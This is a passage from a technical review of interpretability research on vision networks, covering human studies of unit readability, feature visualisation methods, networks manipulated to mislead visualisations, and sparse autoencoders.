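In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much elimination, as in the monkey example, contributes to the scores for two networks from the 2023 study. They kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, at place 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs give almost no information about what the unit responds to, so without elimination participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and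 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), both too far above 50% to be due to chance.

Borowski and colleagues had missed this effect because, in their test without surrounding images, they removed the weakly activating images along with the strongly activating ones. They also measured units before the ReLU, where values can be negative. The lowest-ranked images are then those that push the unit furthest below zero, and these can have a theme of their own, such as corn or monkeys. A participant who recognises that theme can reject one of the new photographs without knowing what activates the unit.

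The size of the effect differs between networks, so their raw scores are not comparable. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 looked slightly more readable than ViT-B/32, at 83% against 80%. The order reverses when each network is compared with its new baseline, because ResNet-50 scores 23 percentage points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 scores about 26 points above.

However, this reversal depends on the method of correction. Suppose that in each trial people either know the answer or guess. A score of 60% for ResNet-50 then means that people find the answer by elimination in 20 of 100 trials and guess correctly in half of the other 80. Similarly, a score of 83% means that they know the answer in 66 trials. The strongly activating images therefore help people find the answer in 46 of the 80 trials they could not solve by elimination, or 57.5%. The same calculation gives 56.9% for ViT-B/32. The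 two networks are practically equal on this measure, which is a safer conclusion than ranking either one higher.

It also gives a rough estimate of how far above chance people are. For ResNet-50's units, they know the answer in a little over half of the trials they could not have settled by elimination. The lower score of 78.8% from 2024 would reduce that share to 47%. These estimates are for the easy version of the task, and they may well be off by several points because they combine scores from different groups of people.

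Elimination inflates the scores for both units and directions, but it probably does not explain why directions score higher. Nobody has measured a baseline for directions, so the correction leaves open whether elimination was easier for them than for units. However, the experiment that controlled for image categories made elimination harder, and directions still scored 8.9 points higher.

### Pointing and describing

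Colin and colleagues concluded that the forced-choice task was unsuitable for comparing networks and designed two tasks that people cannot solve by eliminating a wrong answer. In both, people study a feature using a synthetic image, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heat maps showing where it is active in each photograph. In the first task, they click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the second, they describe the feature in their own words. People can do well on the first task and poorly on the second, because a feature can be active in a predictable place and still be hard to describe.

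Colin and colleagues score a click against the heat map of the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than that of the clicked one, and let *m* be the same share for a pixel with the map's average value. The score is

- 0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is below *m*
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise.

If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel with a higher value than 85% of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click on an average pixel always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

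A person clicking at random would not get quite that score. Random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5*m*, where *m* is the fraction of pixels below average, so they score 0.5 if half the pixels are below average but only 0.40 if 70% are. Real people also don't click at random. Most would probably click on the main object if they had no better idea, which could score well whenever the feature belongs to that object. Running the task with uninformative explanations, as Colin and colleagues did for the forced-choice task, could show how much this habit contributes.

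They measure the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility, measured with CLIP, is how well a description matches crops from the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature have an average plausibility of 0.19. Agreement, measured with a language model, is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

The results come from six vision transformers, not CNNs. Two are supervised networks, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, which learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that people adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions. Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract directions from the last layer of each network. They chose 559 photographs of different kinds of things and tested the three directions that mattered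 most to each network's classification of each photograph. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Network | Pointing (of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
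| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. This fits the earlier finding that newer networks are no easier to interpret. However, all the tested directions were important for ImageNet classes, and this choice may favour networks that learned to classify.

The gap between models on the pointing task also depends on the heat-map method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B stayed first with 73.8, but DINOv3 (72.4) and CLIP (72.2) overtook ViT-S. These foundation models are probably no easier to interpret than ViT-B, but the evidence that all of them are much harder is weaker.

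People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at pointing to them and agreed least about them. People's confidence that a feature is clear is therefore weak evidence on its own. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models looked at generated images for each of 100 directions, described the theme the images had in common and rated how clear that theme was. The study also measured how closely the descriptions agreed, which would show when only some raters saw a theme. But no rater had to predict a direction's response to a new image, so the study would not detect a wrong theme that all the raters shared.

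### Which networks are easier to read

Colin and colleagues compared properties of the six transformers and found that locality best predicted how readable their features were. Locality is the degree to which a feature is active in a small part of the image instead of all over it. They measured it by applying the Hoyer score, which is higher for more compact activity, to heat maps. Ranking the networks by locality gave almost the same order as ranking them by plausibility, with a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means identical order. The correlation was 0.91 for pointing and 0.82 for agreement.

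A plausible reason is that a compact active region gives people something definite to look at, such as an ear or a wheel. When a feature is active over half the image, they have to guess what the active parts have in common. The way clicks are scored does not seem to explain this result, because random clicks score lower when a feature is concentrated in a small region.

But locality may not predict much in CNNs. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested a similar measure, the contrast between neighbouring positions in a unit's activations, and found that it correlated only weakly with people's scores (between −0.24 and 0.14). They compared units within each network, whereas Colin and colleagues compared the averages of whole networks. Locality may therefore correlate with some other difference between the six transformers and not itself make a particular feature easier to understand.

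The second predictor was how well a network matched people's judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Networks that matched a large set of these judgements more closely had more readable features, with correlations of about 0.85 on all three measures. Matching people's judgements of fine visual differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, did not predict readability, and neither did relying on the same parts of an image as people do.

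Six networks are too few to support Colin and colleagues' further conclusion that readability is unrelated to how well a network performs. With six networks, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and several of theirs were sizeable but fell short. Readability correlated negatively with ImageNet accuracy on all three measures (−0.48 to −0.60), and plausibility correlated at −0.77 with the ability to outline objects. These correlations are compatible with the trade-off found in 835 networks with the automated measure, although that measure has the same weaknesses as the forced-choice task.

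### What a correct prediction leaves open

People did well above chance at telling what units respond to in these experiments, and they mostly needed only photographs. This matters for natural interpretability because choosing photographs adds much less structure than a generator does. If a CNN's features were as foreign to people as Offert and Bell suggest, we would not expect people to score 73% on GoogLeNet's units after seeing a single strongly activating photograph. They could not have reached that score by elimination, because those trials had no weakly activating images.

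Even a perfect score on the forced-choice task does not show that a unit has only one meaning. If a unit responds to dogs and half as strongly to cars, people would miss the cars, as AlexNet's crowd workers would have, because the strongly activating images and the correct answer all show dogs. If the unit responds equally to both, the nine images show a mixture of dogs and cars, and people can correctly match a new photograph of either.

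One way to address this is to measure separately whether a unit responds to several concepts. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts a unit's example images into vectors that represent their meaning. It then computes one score for how clear their common theme is and another, called polysemanticity, for whether they fall into several distinct themes. It compares these scores with people's judgements in user studies. The polysemanticity score would detect a unit that responds equally to dogs and cars, but it would miss one that responds to both but more strongly to dogs if the examples include only the images that produce the strongest responses.

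People can also choose the right photograph for the wrong reason. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel give the example of a unit that detects feathers. The photographs that activate it most will show birds, so they also contain beaks, claws and blue sky. Someone who thinks the unit detects beaks will choose correctly just as often as someone who thinks it detects feathers, because a new photograph of a bird usually has both.

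Telling such explanations apart requires changing one part of an image and leaving the rest alone. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people knew which part of a photograph a unit was responding to by asking them to predict how covering part of it would change the unit's response. People were right 60% of the time without any pictures to help them, perhaps because covering the main object is usually a good guess, and only 68% of the time with synthetic images of what activates the unit. Other kinds of picture helped about as much as the synthetic images.

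## Whether feature visualisations show what a unit encodes

In the forced-choice tests, photographs helped people more than synthetic images did, even though the synthetic images were optimised for the unit. One possible reason is that the synthetic images misrepresent the unit. This would fit Offert and Bell's claim that every constraint that makes a feature visualisation easier to read also makes it less faithful to the network. Whether they are right depends on what each constraint adds to the image and on what the image is supposed to be faithful to.

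### From noise to a picture

Feature visualisation relies on activation maximisation, which resembles training except that the network's weights stay fixed and the image changes.

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the activation *a*(*x*) of the chosen unit.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how much a small increase would change the activation.
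4. Change every pixel value in proportion to its gradient: *x* ← *x* + η ∂*a*/∂*x*, where η sets the size of the step.
5. Return to step 2, usually a few hundred times.

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that activation maximisation is a non-convex problem. The activation has many peaks, and the search climbs to one near its starting point, though a higher peak may exist elsewhere. The method works for directions as well as units. *SALVE* (2025), for example, applies it to features from a sparse autoencoder.

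Without constraints, optimising an image to maximise a unit's activation almost always produces fine-grained noise, because nothing requires neighbouring pixels to be alike. For example, if four pixels in a row have gradients 3, −2, 3 and −2, and each can change by at most 1, brightening all four by 1 raises the activation by 3 − 2 + 3 − 2 = 2. Brightening the first and third and darkening the other two raises it by 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 10, so the search produces stripes one pixel wide. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so many small gains can add up to a very high activation without forming any shape.

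In photographs, however, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so stripes like these are rare, and the unit's response depends mainly on changes of the first kind.

### What the constraints add

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty, so that the search maximises *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*). A common choice for *R* is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the example, the stripes have a total variation of 6 (three neighbouring pairs that each differ by 2) and the uniform change has none. With λ = 2, the stripes score 10 − 12 = −2 and the uniform change still scores 2, so the search now selects the uniform change. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, object that such penalties also suppress real fine detail such as edges, as does blurring the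 image between steps. The resulting visualisation would misrepresent a unit that detects a fine grating.

Jitter shifts the image by a few pixels at random before each step. If the four stripes move by one pixel, their effect changes from 10 to −10, so it averages zero over the two positions. The uniform change has an effect of 2 in both positions. Jitter therefore favours patterns that still activate the unit when they shift slightly. A unit that recognises an object in photographs must respond to it despite such shifts. Small random rotations and changes of scale work in the same way.

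In 2017, Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert combined such transformations with a search that adjusts an image's Fourier transform instead of its pixels. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine ripples. Their method gives the broad waves more weight, so the search builds up coarse structure more readily, though it can still add ripples if they raise the activation enough. According to Fel and colleagues, the method needed at least a dozen transformations for VGG and fails on more recent networks however many are added. The pictures it produced for a vision transformer contained far more fine ripples than photographs do.

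Nguyen and colleagues' generator is a much stronger constraint, because the search adjusts only the generator's input, not the pixels. If a unit responds to hooves, the search may find an input that makes the generator draw a whole horse, including a head and a mane that the unit may ignore. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the generator's contribution from the network's. They also left such methods out of their comparison, arguing that a learned prior would inevitably make the pictures score as more natural.

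Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). Their own method, MACO, takes only the magnitudes from photographs. It fixes them at their average over a collection such as ImageNet and searches only over the phases. People recognise objects mainly from the phases, so this fixes how much fine detail the picture has but lets the shapes depend on the network. MACO needs no λ and uses only random crops and added noise as transformations.

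### More legible without a lower activation

Fel and colleagues measured the effect of removing these constraints from pictures of the output units of FlexiViT, a vision transformer. They recorded the logit the pictures reached for their class and the distance between the pictures and real photographs of that class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. A shorter distance means a more natural picture, and naturalness is a rough stand-in for legibility. The figures for MACO were measured without an optional mask that hides unimportant parts of the picture.

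| Method | Logit | Distance from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.05 | 618 |
| MACO without crops | 8.18 | 680 |
| MACO without crops or noise | 11.7 | 707 |
| 2017 frequency method | 3.22 | 673 |
| 2017 frequency method without transformations | 12.4 | 736 |

Removing constraints within each method raises the activation and makes the pictures less natural, as Offert and Bell would predict. Their prediction fails when the methods are compared, because MACO's pictures are more natural than those of the 2017 method and also activate the output units more strongly. If a better-chosen constraint can improve both legibility and activation, the two cannot be inversely proportional.

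Apart from activation, faithfulness can also be judged by whether the picture contains what the network associates with the class. To test this, Fel and colleagues showed six other classifiers pictures of ResNetV2's classes. The classifiers recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of MACO's pictures, but in 20% to 64% of those from the 2017 method. MACO imposes the same magnitudes on every class, so whatever identifies the class must have come from ResNetV2.

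The clearer pictures also helped people predict what a network would do. Fel and colleagues showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph, each with different parts covered, and asked which would activate an output unit more. People did better with MACO's pictures than with those from the 2017 method, which gave no significant advantage over seeing no pictures. This suggests that the legible pictures are not mostly artefacts of the tool. However, the test covered only output units, which are each trained to respond to a named class.

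### Sampling instead of maximising

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* criticises all these methods for looking for a single best image. Maximising *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) is the same as finding the peak of a probability distribution proportional to exp(*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)), so the penalty λ*R*(*x*) acts as a crude model of what images are like. Even with a good model, the peak can be atypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence contains about 600 heads. Likewise, the image at the peak may be an exaggeration that resembles no image in which the unit is normally active.

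The alternative is to draw several images from a distribution

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(β*a*(*x*)),

where *p* is the distribution of natural images and β sets how strongly to favour active ones. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one differs least from natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a unit has activation 0 for 90% of photographs, 1 for 9% and 2 for 1%. With β = 2.3, each extra point of activation makes an image about ten times as likely, so each group makes up roughly a third of the sample. People would then see the moderate responses that a list of top images leaves out.

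In practice, *p* comes from a diffusion model, which turns noise into a realistic image step by step, and the method nudges each step towards higher activation. People and AI models rated the clarity of the resulting images for 100 features from a convolutional version of DINOv3. The human raters found them considerably clearer than MACO's images, scoring them 2.92 against 1.92 on a scale from 1 to 4, while average activation was nearly the same, at 16.2 against 16.5 for MACO.

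But a diffusion model, like a generator, can invent content, and a high activation does not rule this out. In another experiment in the same study, the search had to satisfy a text prompt as well as activate a feature. As the images came to match the prompt more closely, their content changed a great deal, but the activation stayed between 16 and 18. Very different pictures can therefore activate a feature about equally, and the added guidance determines which of them appears. The study also acknowledges that a model of natural images may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural evidence that the network uses.

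### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can be completely unrelated to a unit's behaviour on photographs. They added a small circuit to GoogLeNet. One part is a classifier whose output *z* is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. Let *F* be the activation of a unit for feathers, *D* that of a unit for doughnuts, and *k* a number larger than either. The new unit computes

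*A* = ReLU(*D* − *kz*) + ReLU(*F* + *kz* − *k*).

Suppose *D* = 8, *F* = 5 and *k* = 100. For a photograph, the first term is ReLU(−92) = 0 and the second is 5, so *A* behaves like the feather unit. For a synthetic image, the first term is 8 and the second is ReLU(−95) = 0, so *A* behaves like the doughnut unit, and its visualisation shows doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to swap the visualisations of every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the circuit's classifier distinguished photographs from synthetic images correctly about 99.5% of the time.

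A second trick needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does, so one can add units that respond only to these extreme activations and stay at zero for photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to give all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) later obtained a similar result without adding parts to the network. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, they retrained existing networks so that the visualisation of a chosen feature became an unrelated picture. In one network, the visualisation of the assault-rifle feature showed a penguin after retraining, but the feature distinguished assault rifles from other images as well as it had before.

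Nothing in ordinary training favours such devices, so these experiments do not show that visualisations of an ordinarily trained network are wrong. They matter most to an auditor who examines someone else's network. An auditor who also looked at the photographs that most activated the manipulated features would have noticed the mismatch, because these had changed much less than the visualisations. When Bareeva and colleagues compared the top 100 photographs before and after the manipulation, about 91 were the same for the assault-rifle feature and about 72 for a wolf-spider feature. Geirhos and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate the top photographs too.

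### Whether pictures and photographs activate the same units

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks have a similar problem by passing visualisations through an unmodified GoogLeNet. If a visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does. They used the 2017 method to make ten visualisations for each of ten classes, and compared activations in each layer using a rank correlation. They then rescaled the results so that 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class.

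The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and increased only in the last third. In those earlier layers, a visualisation for "cat" was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. Two photographs of the same class from a dataset with no ImageNet classes still resembled each other much more than the visualisations resembled photographs, so unfamiliar images in general do not have this effect. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

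This is the best evidence that something is wrong with visualisations of ordinary networks, but the conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A picture crowded with forty cats' eyes and no bodies would activate the early and middle layers very differently from a photograph of a cat. It could still correctly show that the output unit responds to cats' eyes, while misrepresenting how eyes, fur and ears combine in a photograph. The experiment also tests only one visualisation method on the output units of one network, so visualisations of hidden units, or those made with a method such as MACO, might do better.

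Geirhos and colleagues did not run the same test on unconstrained noise, a comparison that is crucial for assessing the supposed trade-off. Offert and Bell's view implies that noise is the more faithful picture, but if faithfulness means being processed like a photograph, noise would probably score at least as badly as the images that were tested.

Even a visualisation that passed the test might not show what its unit encodes. Geirhos and colleagues note that if the training photographs always show cows on grass, a grass unit's visualisation could pass by showing realistic cows on grass.

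### What a maximum leaves unknown

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no improvement in the pictures can guarantee correct predictions. Suppose someone knows exactly which images activate a unit most and least, and that the activations are 10 and 0. As the least activating image gradually fades into the most activating one, one possible unit stays at 0 until halfway and then climbs to 10. Another climbs to 10 by halfway and stays there. Both units have the same highest and lowest images, but for the image in the middle one gives 0 and the other gives 10. Any single prediction for that image is therefore off by at least 5 for one of the units, which is no better than always guessing 5.

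The theorem guarantees such a pair for any non-constant unit, even if we know that the unit belongs to a neural network or that its activation never falls as pixels get brighter. Predictions become reliable only under very strong assumptions, for example that the activation is a straight-line function of a single number.

This worst-case result does not show how often training produces units that behave so differently from what their visualisations suggest. Geirhos and colleagues leave that as an open problem. They accept that people predict GoogLeNet's unit responses from synthetic images well above chance, and explain that this may be because people's guesses suit the units that training tends to produce.

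The theorem concerns the true maximum of a unit's activation, and unconstrained search comes closer to that than any other method. The noise it produces is therefore no better a guide to the unit's other responses than a legible picture, so the theorem doesn't support the idea that legibility makes a picture unfaithful. The proof also extends to the photographs that activate the unit most, which makes it an argument against relying on extreme examples of any kind.

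### The version of the trade-off that survives

Several of these problems are less serious when a visualisation is treated as a hypothesis. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and combining them with real images. *Probing the Probes* (2025) combines the two for directions that stand for concepts such as "boat" and "horse". Its unconstrained visualisations contained high-frequency artefacts, but those made with random transformations agreed with the photographs that best matched each direction. The study judged this agreement by eye, and agreement would not reveal a cue that always accompanies the concept.

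Editing photographs can reveal such a cue, because erasing the grass stops a grass unit from responding but erasing the cow does not. This check works however the visualisation was made, so even one made with a generator can lead to a well-supported claim. Editing photographs can also test the constraints on a visualisation. If smoothing away the fine noise in many photographs hardly alters a unit's activation, a penalty that removes such noise from the visualisation removes little that the unit normally uses.

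How much correction a visualisation needs to be legible also depends on the network. Fel and colleagues note that high-frequency patterns are less common in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, so their pictures need less correction. Geirhos and colleagues found that synthetic images and photographs activated units to more similar degrees in one such ResNet-50, and that some units responded slightly more to a photograph. But the synthetic images were still easy to distinguish from photographs, and the same manipulations still worked.

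Offert and Bell's law therefore fails as a general statement about legibility and faithfulness. The law is still right that a constraint cannot raise the highest activation a given search can reach, but its more useful part concerns where a picture's content comes from. The more specific the content a constraint can supply by itself, the weaker that content is as evidence about the unit. A smoothness penalty or MACO's fixed magnitudes cannot supply a snout, so a snout in the picture is good evidence that the network responds to something like one. A generator or diffusion model can supply the whole dog, so finding out which parts of the dog the unit responds to requires a test on altered photographs.

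## Whether dictionary learning finds the network's own features

A feature visualisation shows what one direction responds to, but someone must first choose the direction. A layer with 2,048 units has infinitely many directions, and most of them mix features arbitrarily. Dictionary learning searches for directions that don't, by writing each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned set, called a dictionary. People found these directions easier to interpret than units, but the network may not use them. The search relies on assumptions about what features are like, and different assumptions lead to different directions.

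### Factorising activations

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to explain how a CNN recognises a class.

1. Collect the photographs that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong.
2. Cut random crops from them and enlarge each crop to the size of a full image.
3. Run the crops through the network up to a chosen layer and average each unit's values over all positions. With *n* crops and *p* units, this gives a matrix *A* with *n* rows and *p* columns. It has no negative entries if the layer ends in a ReLU.
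4. Find two smaller matrices, *Z* and *D*, that minimise ½‖*A* − *ZDᵀ*‖² without containing any negative entries. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared entries.
5. For each direction, look at the crops that contain most of it.

Each column of *D* is a direction, and each row of *Z* gives the weights for combining those directions to approximate one crop. Because the entries of both matrices can't be negative, the directions can't cancel each other. An exact solution is impractical to compute, so the algorithm alternates between improving *Z* with *D* fixed and improving *D* with *Z* fixed.

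The directions for the class "chain saw" in a ResNet50 seemed to correspond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The method also suggested why a ResNet50 classified an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential directions matched dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

When the crops for a direction have no clear theme, CRAFT takes the 10% with the highest strengths and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues tested this step by showing people five crops from one class, one of which belonged to a different direction. Without it, experts picked out the odd crop 70% of the time and lay people 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With it, the scores rose to 75% and 67%, but only the lay people's improvement was statistically significant.

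NMF can have several equally good solutions. Suppose a layer with two units produces the activation vectors (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). The directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) reproduce all three exactly, because the third vector is the sum of the first two. The directions of the individual units, (1, 0) and (0, 1), also reproduce all three exactly, so NMF could return either pair. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may not be unique, though their results varied little between runs.

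### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) favours solutions in which few directions are active at once. In the example, describing the three vectors takes four non-zero strengths with the slanted directions and six with the units, so an SAE would favour the slanted directions. This is the wrong choice if one unit detects cows, the other detects grass, and the photographs happen to show them together.

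Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe an SAE with two equations:

*z* = *g*(*Wᵀx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *c*.

The first equation turns an activation vector *x* into a list of strengths *z*, and the second uses the directions in *D* to reconstruct *x*. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c* to minimise the sum, over many activation vectors, of

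‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *zᵢ*.

The function *g* is often a ReLU. The penalty λ raises the loss when directions are active. The directions in *D* have a maximum length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening them and shrinking the strengths. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest strengths. With *k* = 2, values of 5, 1, 3 and −2 before *g* become strengths of 5, 0, 3 and 0.

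The penalty also distorts the strengths. If the only direction present has length 1 and strength *a*, the best *z* minimises (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which gives *z* = *a* − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 1 becomes 0.8, and any strength of 0.2 or less becomes 0.

NMF and SAEs are closely related. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, point out that several methods minimise the same reconstruction error under different restrictions:

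| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| K-means | Each activation vector uses exactly one direction |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | All directions are at right angles |
| NMF | Directions and strengths contain no negative values |
| SAE | Few strengths are non-zero, and a small network computes them |

The analyst also chooses how many directions to look for, how sparse their strengths should be and which activations to use. CRAFT looks for far fewer directions than the layer has units, usually for one class at a time. SAEs usually learn more directions than the layer has units and are trained on activations from a whole dataset.

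### Curves, shadows and barbers

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers of GoogLeNet. Cammarata and colleagues had already studied that network's curve detectors, but some curve orientations had no unit that responded to them. Gorton measured how the SAE directions responded to artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some directions matched known curve units, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations.

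The SAEs also split units that were hard to interpret. One early unit, which previous researchers could not classify, split into directions for brightness gradients, colour contrast and striped patterns. Another unit responded to curves at two very different orientations. Its SAE produced a direction for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third direction was an error and trained two more SAEs with a larger λ. The third direction's maximum activation fell, and those of the two single-curve directions rose.

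This fits Gorton's suspicion but also shows that the answer depends on a setting the analyst chooses. The next layer's weights would be a more direct check. If some units there use one curve without the other, the network treats the two as separate features.

Gorton calls the work a "very early report" and gives examples rather than a systematic measurement. In two of the layers, the SAEs covered only one of several parallel branches, each with its own filter size, because Gorton assumed that features stay within a branch. Training a later SAE on a whole layer showed that many features probably spread across branches, so the original SAEs would have missed some. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of features that also spread across layers.

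*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that SAEs have had limited use in vision compared with language. But Fel and colleagues found some very specific directions among the 16,000 in their dictionary for the vision transformer DINOv2. One was active on the shadows of dogs, another on barbers but not on their clients, and a third on the edges of petals. They speculate that DINOv2 might use the shadow direction to judge depth.

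### Good reconstructions from different dictionaries

Reconstruction error is the most common test of a dictionary. A large error shows that the dictionary is incomplete, but even an error of zero does not show that its directions are the network's own. Both pairs of directions in the two-unit example had an error of zero, and rotating a layer's axes also preserves all its information.

Retraining the same SAE with a different random seed is a stricter test. Fel and colleagues did this four times for each method on the same DINOv2 activations. They paired the directions in two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are versions of NMF that allow negative activations.

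| Method | Variance reconstructed | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| SAE with a λ penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The TopK SAE reconstructed the activations best, but the directions it learned in different training runs matched poorly. Barez and colleagues list this kind of instability among the known failure modes of SAEs. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues interpret a stability score near 0.5 to mean that half the directions reappear and half are new. The score is an average, so it would be the same if every direction instead had an imperfect match about 57 degrees away.

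When the directions vary between runs, one dictionary is not a complete list of the layer's features, but the directions it finds can still be real. If a layer has 10,000 features and a dictionary has room for only 5,000, two runs could each find real features and still share only half of them.

Fel and colleagues' solution, the archetypal SAE, requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. It uses 32,000 cluster centres in place of all the vectors to keep the computation manageable. The relaxed version lets directions differ slightly from these averages. This greatly improved agreement without much loss of accuracy.

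But the method makes agreement more likely whether or not the directions are right, because runs that use the same centres build their directions from those centres and, in the published pseudocode, start from the same directions. The restriction can also exclude the right directions. No average of (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3) points along (1, 0) or (0, 1), so a strict archetypal SAE could not find the units in that example, even if they were the network's features.

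Agreement is therefore more informative alongside tests with a known answer. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects from a known set and trained dictionaries on a network's responses, with one direction per object. They measured how accurately each object's best direction showed whether the object was present. For ResNet50, the TopK SAE scored 82% on average and the strict archetypal SAE 96%. The sets contained between 9 and 20 objects, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, which makes the 82% less impressive. The archetypal SAE clearly did better, but both dictionaries were given the right number of directions, which nobody knows in advance outside such a test.

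In another test, Fel and colleagues compared each dictionary with directions that the network certainly relies on, the weight vectors that its last layer uses to compute class scores. For each class, they found the most similar dictionary direction, then averaged the similarities across classes. With 32,000 directions, the TopK SAE scored 0.31 for ResNet50 and 0.17 for ConvNeXt, while the relaxed archetypal SAE reached up to 0.62 and 0.56. Even a perfect dictionary might score below 1, because a class such as "rabbit" can be a combination of ears, paws and fur, each with its own direction.

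### Readable directions in untrained networks

Readable directions could also come from the photographs or texts that pass through a network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights. For 100 directions sampled from each SAE, another language model described what activated each direction, then used the description to judge which marked words had activated it.

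The scores for trained and random models were often similar, and in the largest model they overlapped. In a control that replaced each word with new random noise each time it appeared, the scores were close to chance. An SAE can therefore find readable directions in a network that has learned nothing, as long as the input has some structure. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve or amplify sparse patterns already in the text.

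Training still had effects that these scores did not measure. In trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they mostly remained tied to one word or a few. The gap in scores was larger for the smaller models. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

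The same caution applies to CNNs, especially their early layers. Even a random filter responds differently to horizontal and vertical edges, so finding an interpretable edge direction is weak evidence that the network learned it. A full family of curve detectors is less likely to arise by chance, but Gorton did not check this by running an SAE on an untrained GoogLeNet.

### The shapes an SAE can find

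Hindupur and colleagues work out which features each kind of SAE can isolate. In a ReLU SAE, a direction becomes active when a weighted sum of the units' activations exceeds a threshold, so the activation vectors that switch it on all lie on one side of a flat boundary.

Suppose a unit has a value near 0 for clear air, 1 for mist and 3 for dense fog. A ReLU direction applied to this unit can be active for everything above 2, which isolates fog, or for everything above 0.5, which includes both mist and fog. It cannot be active only for mist. If the rest of the network treats mist as a separate feature, the SAE will not find it.

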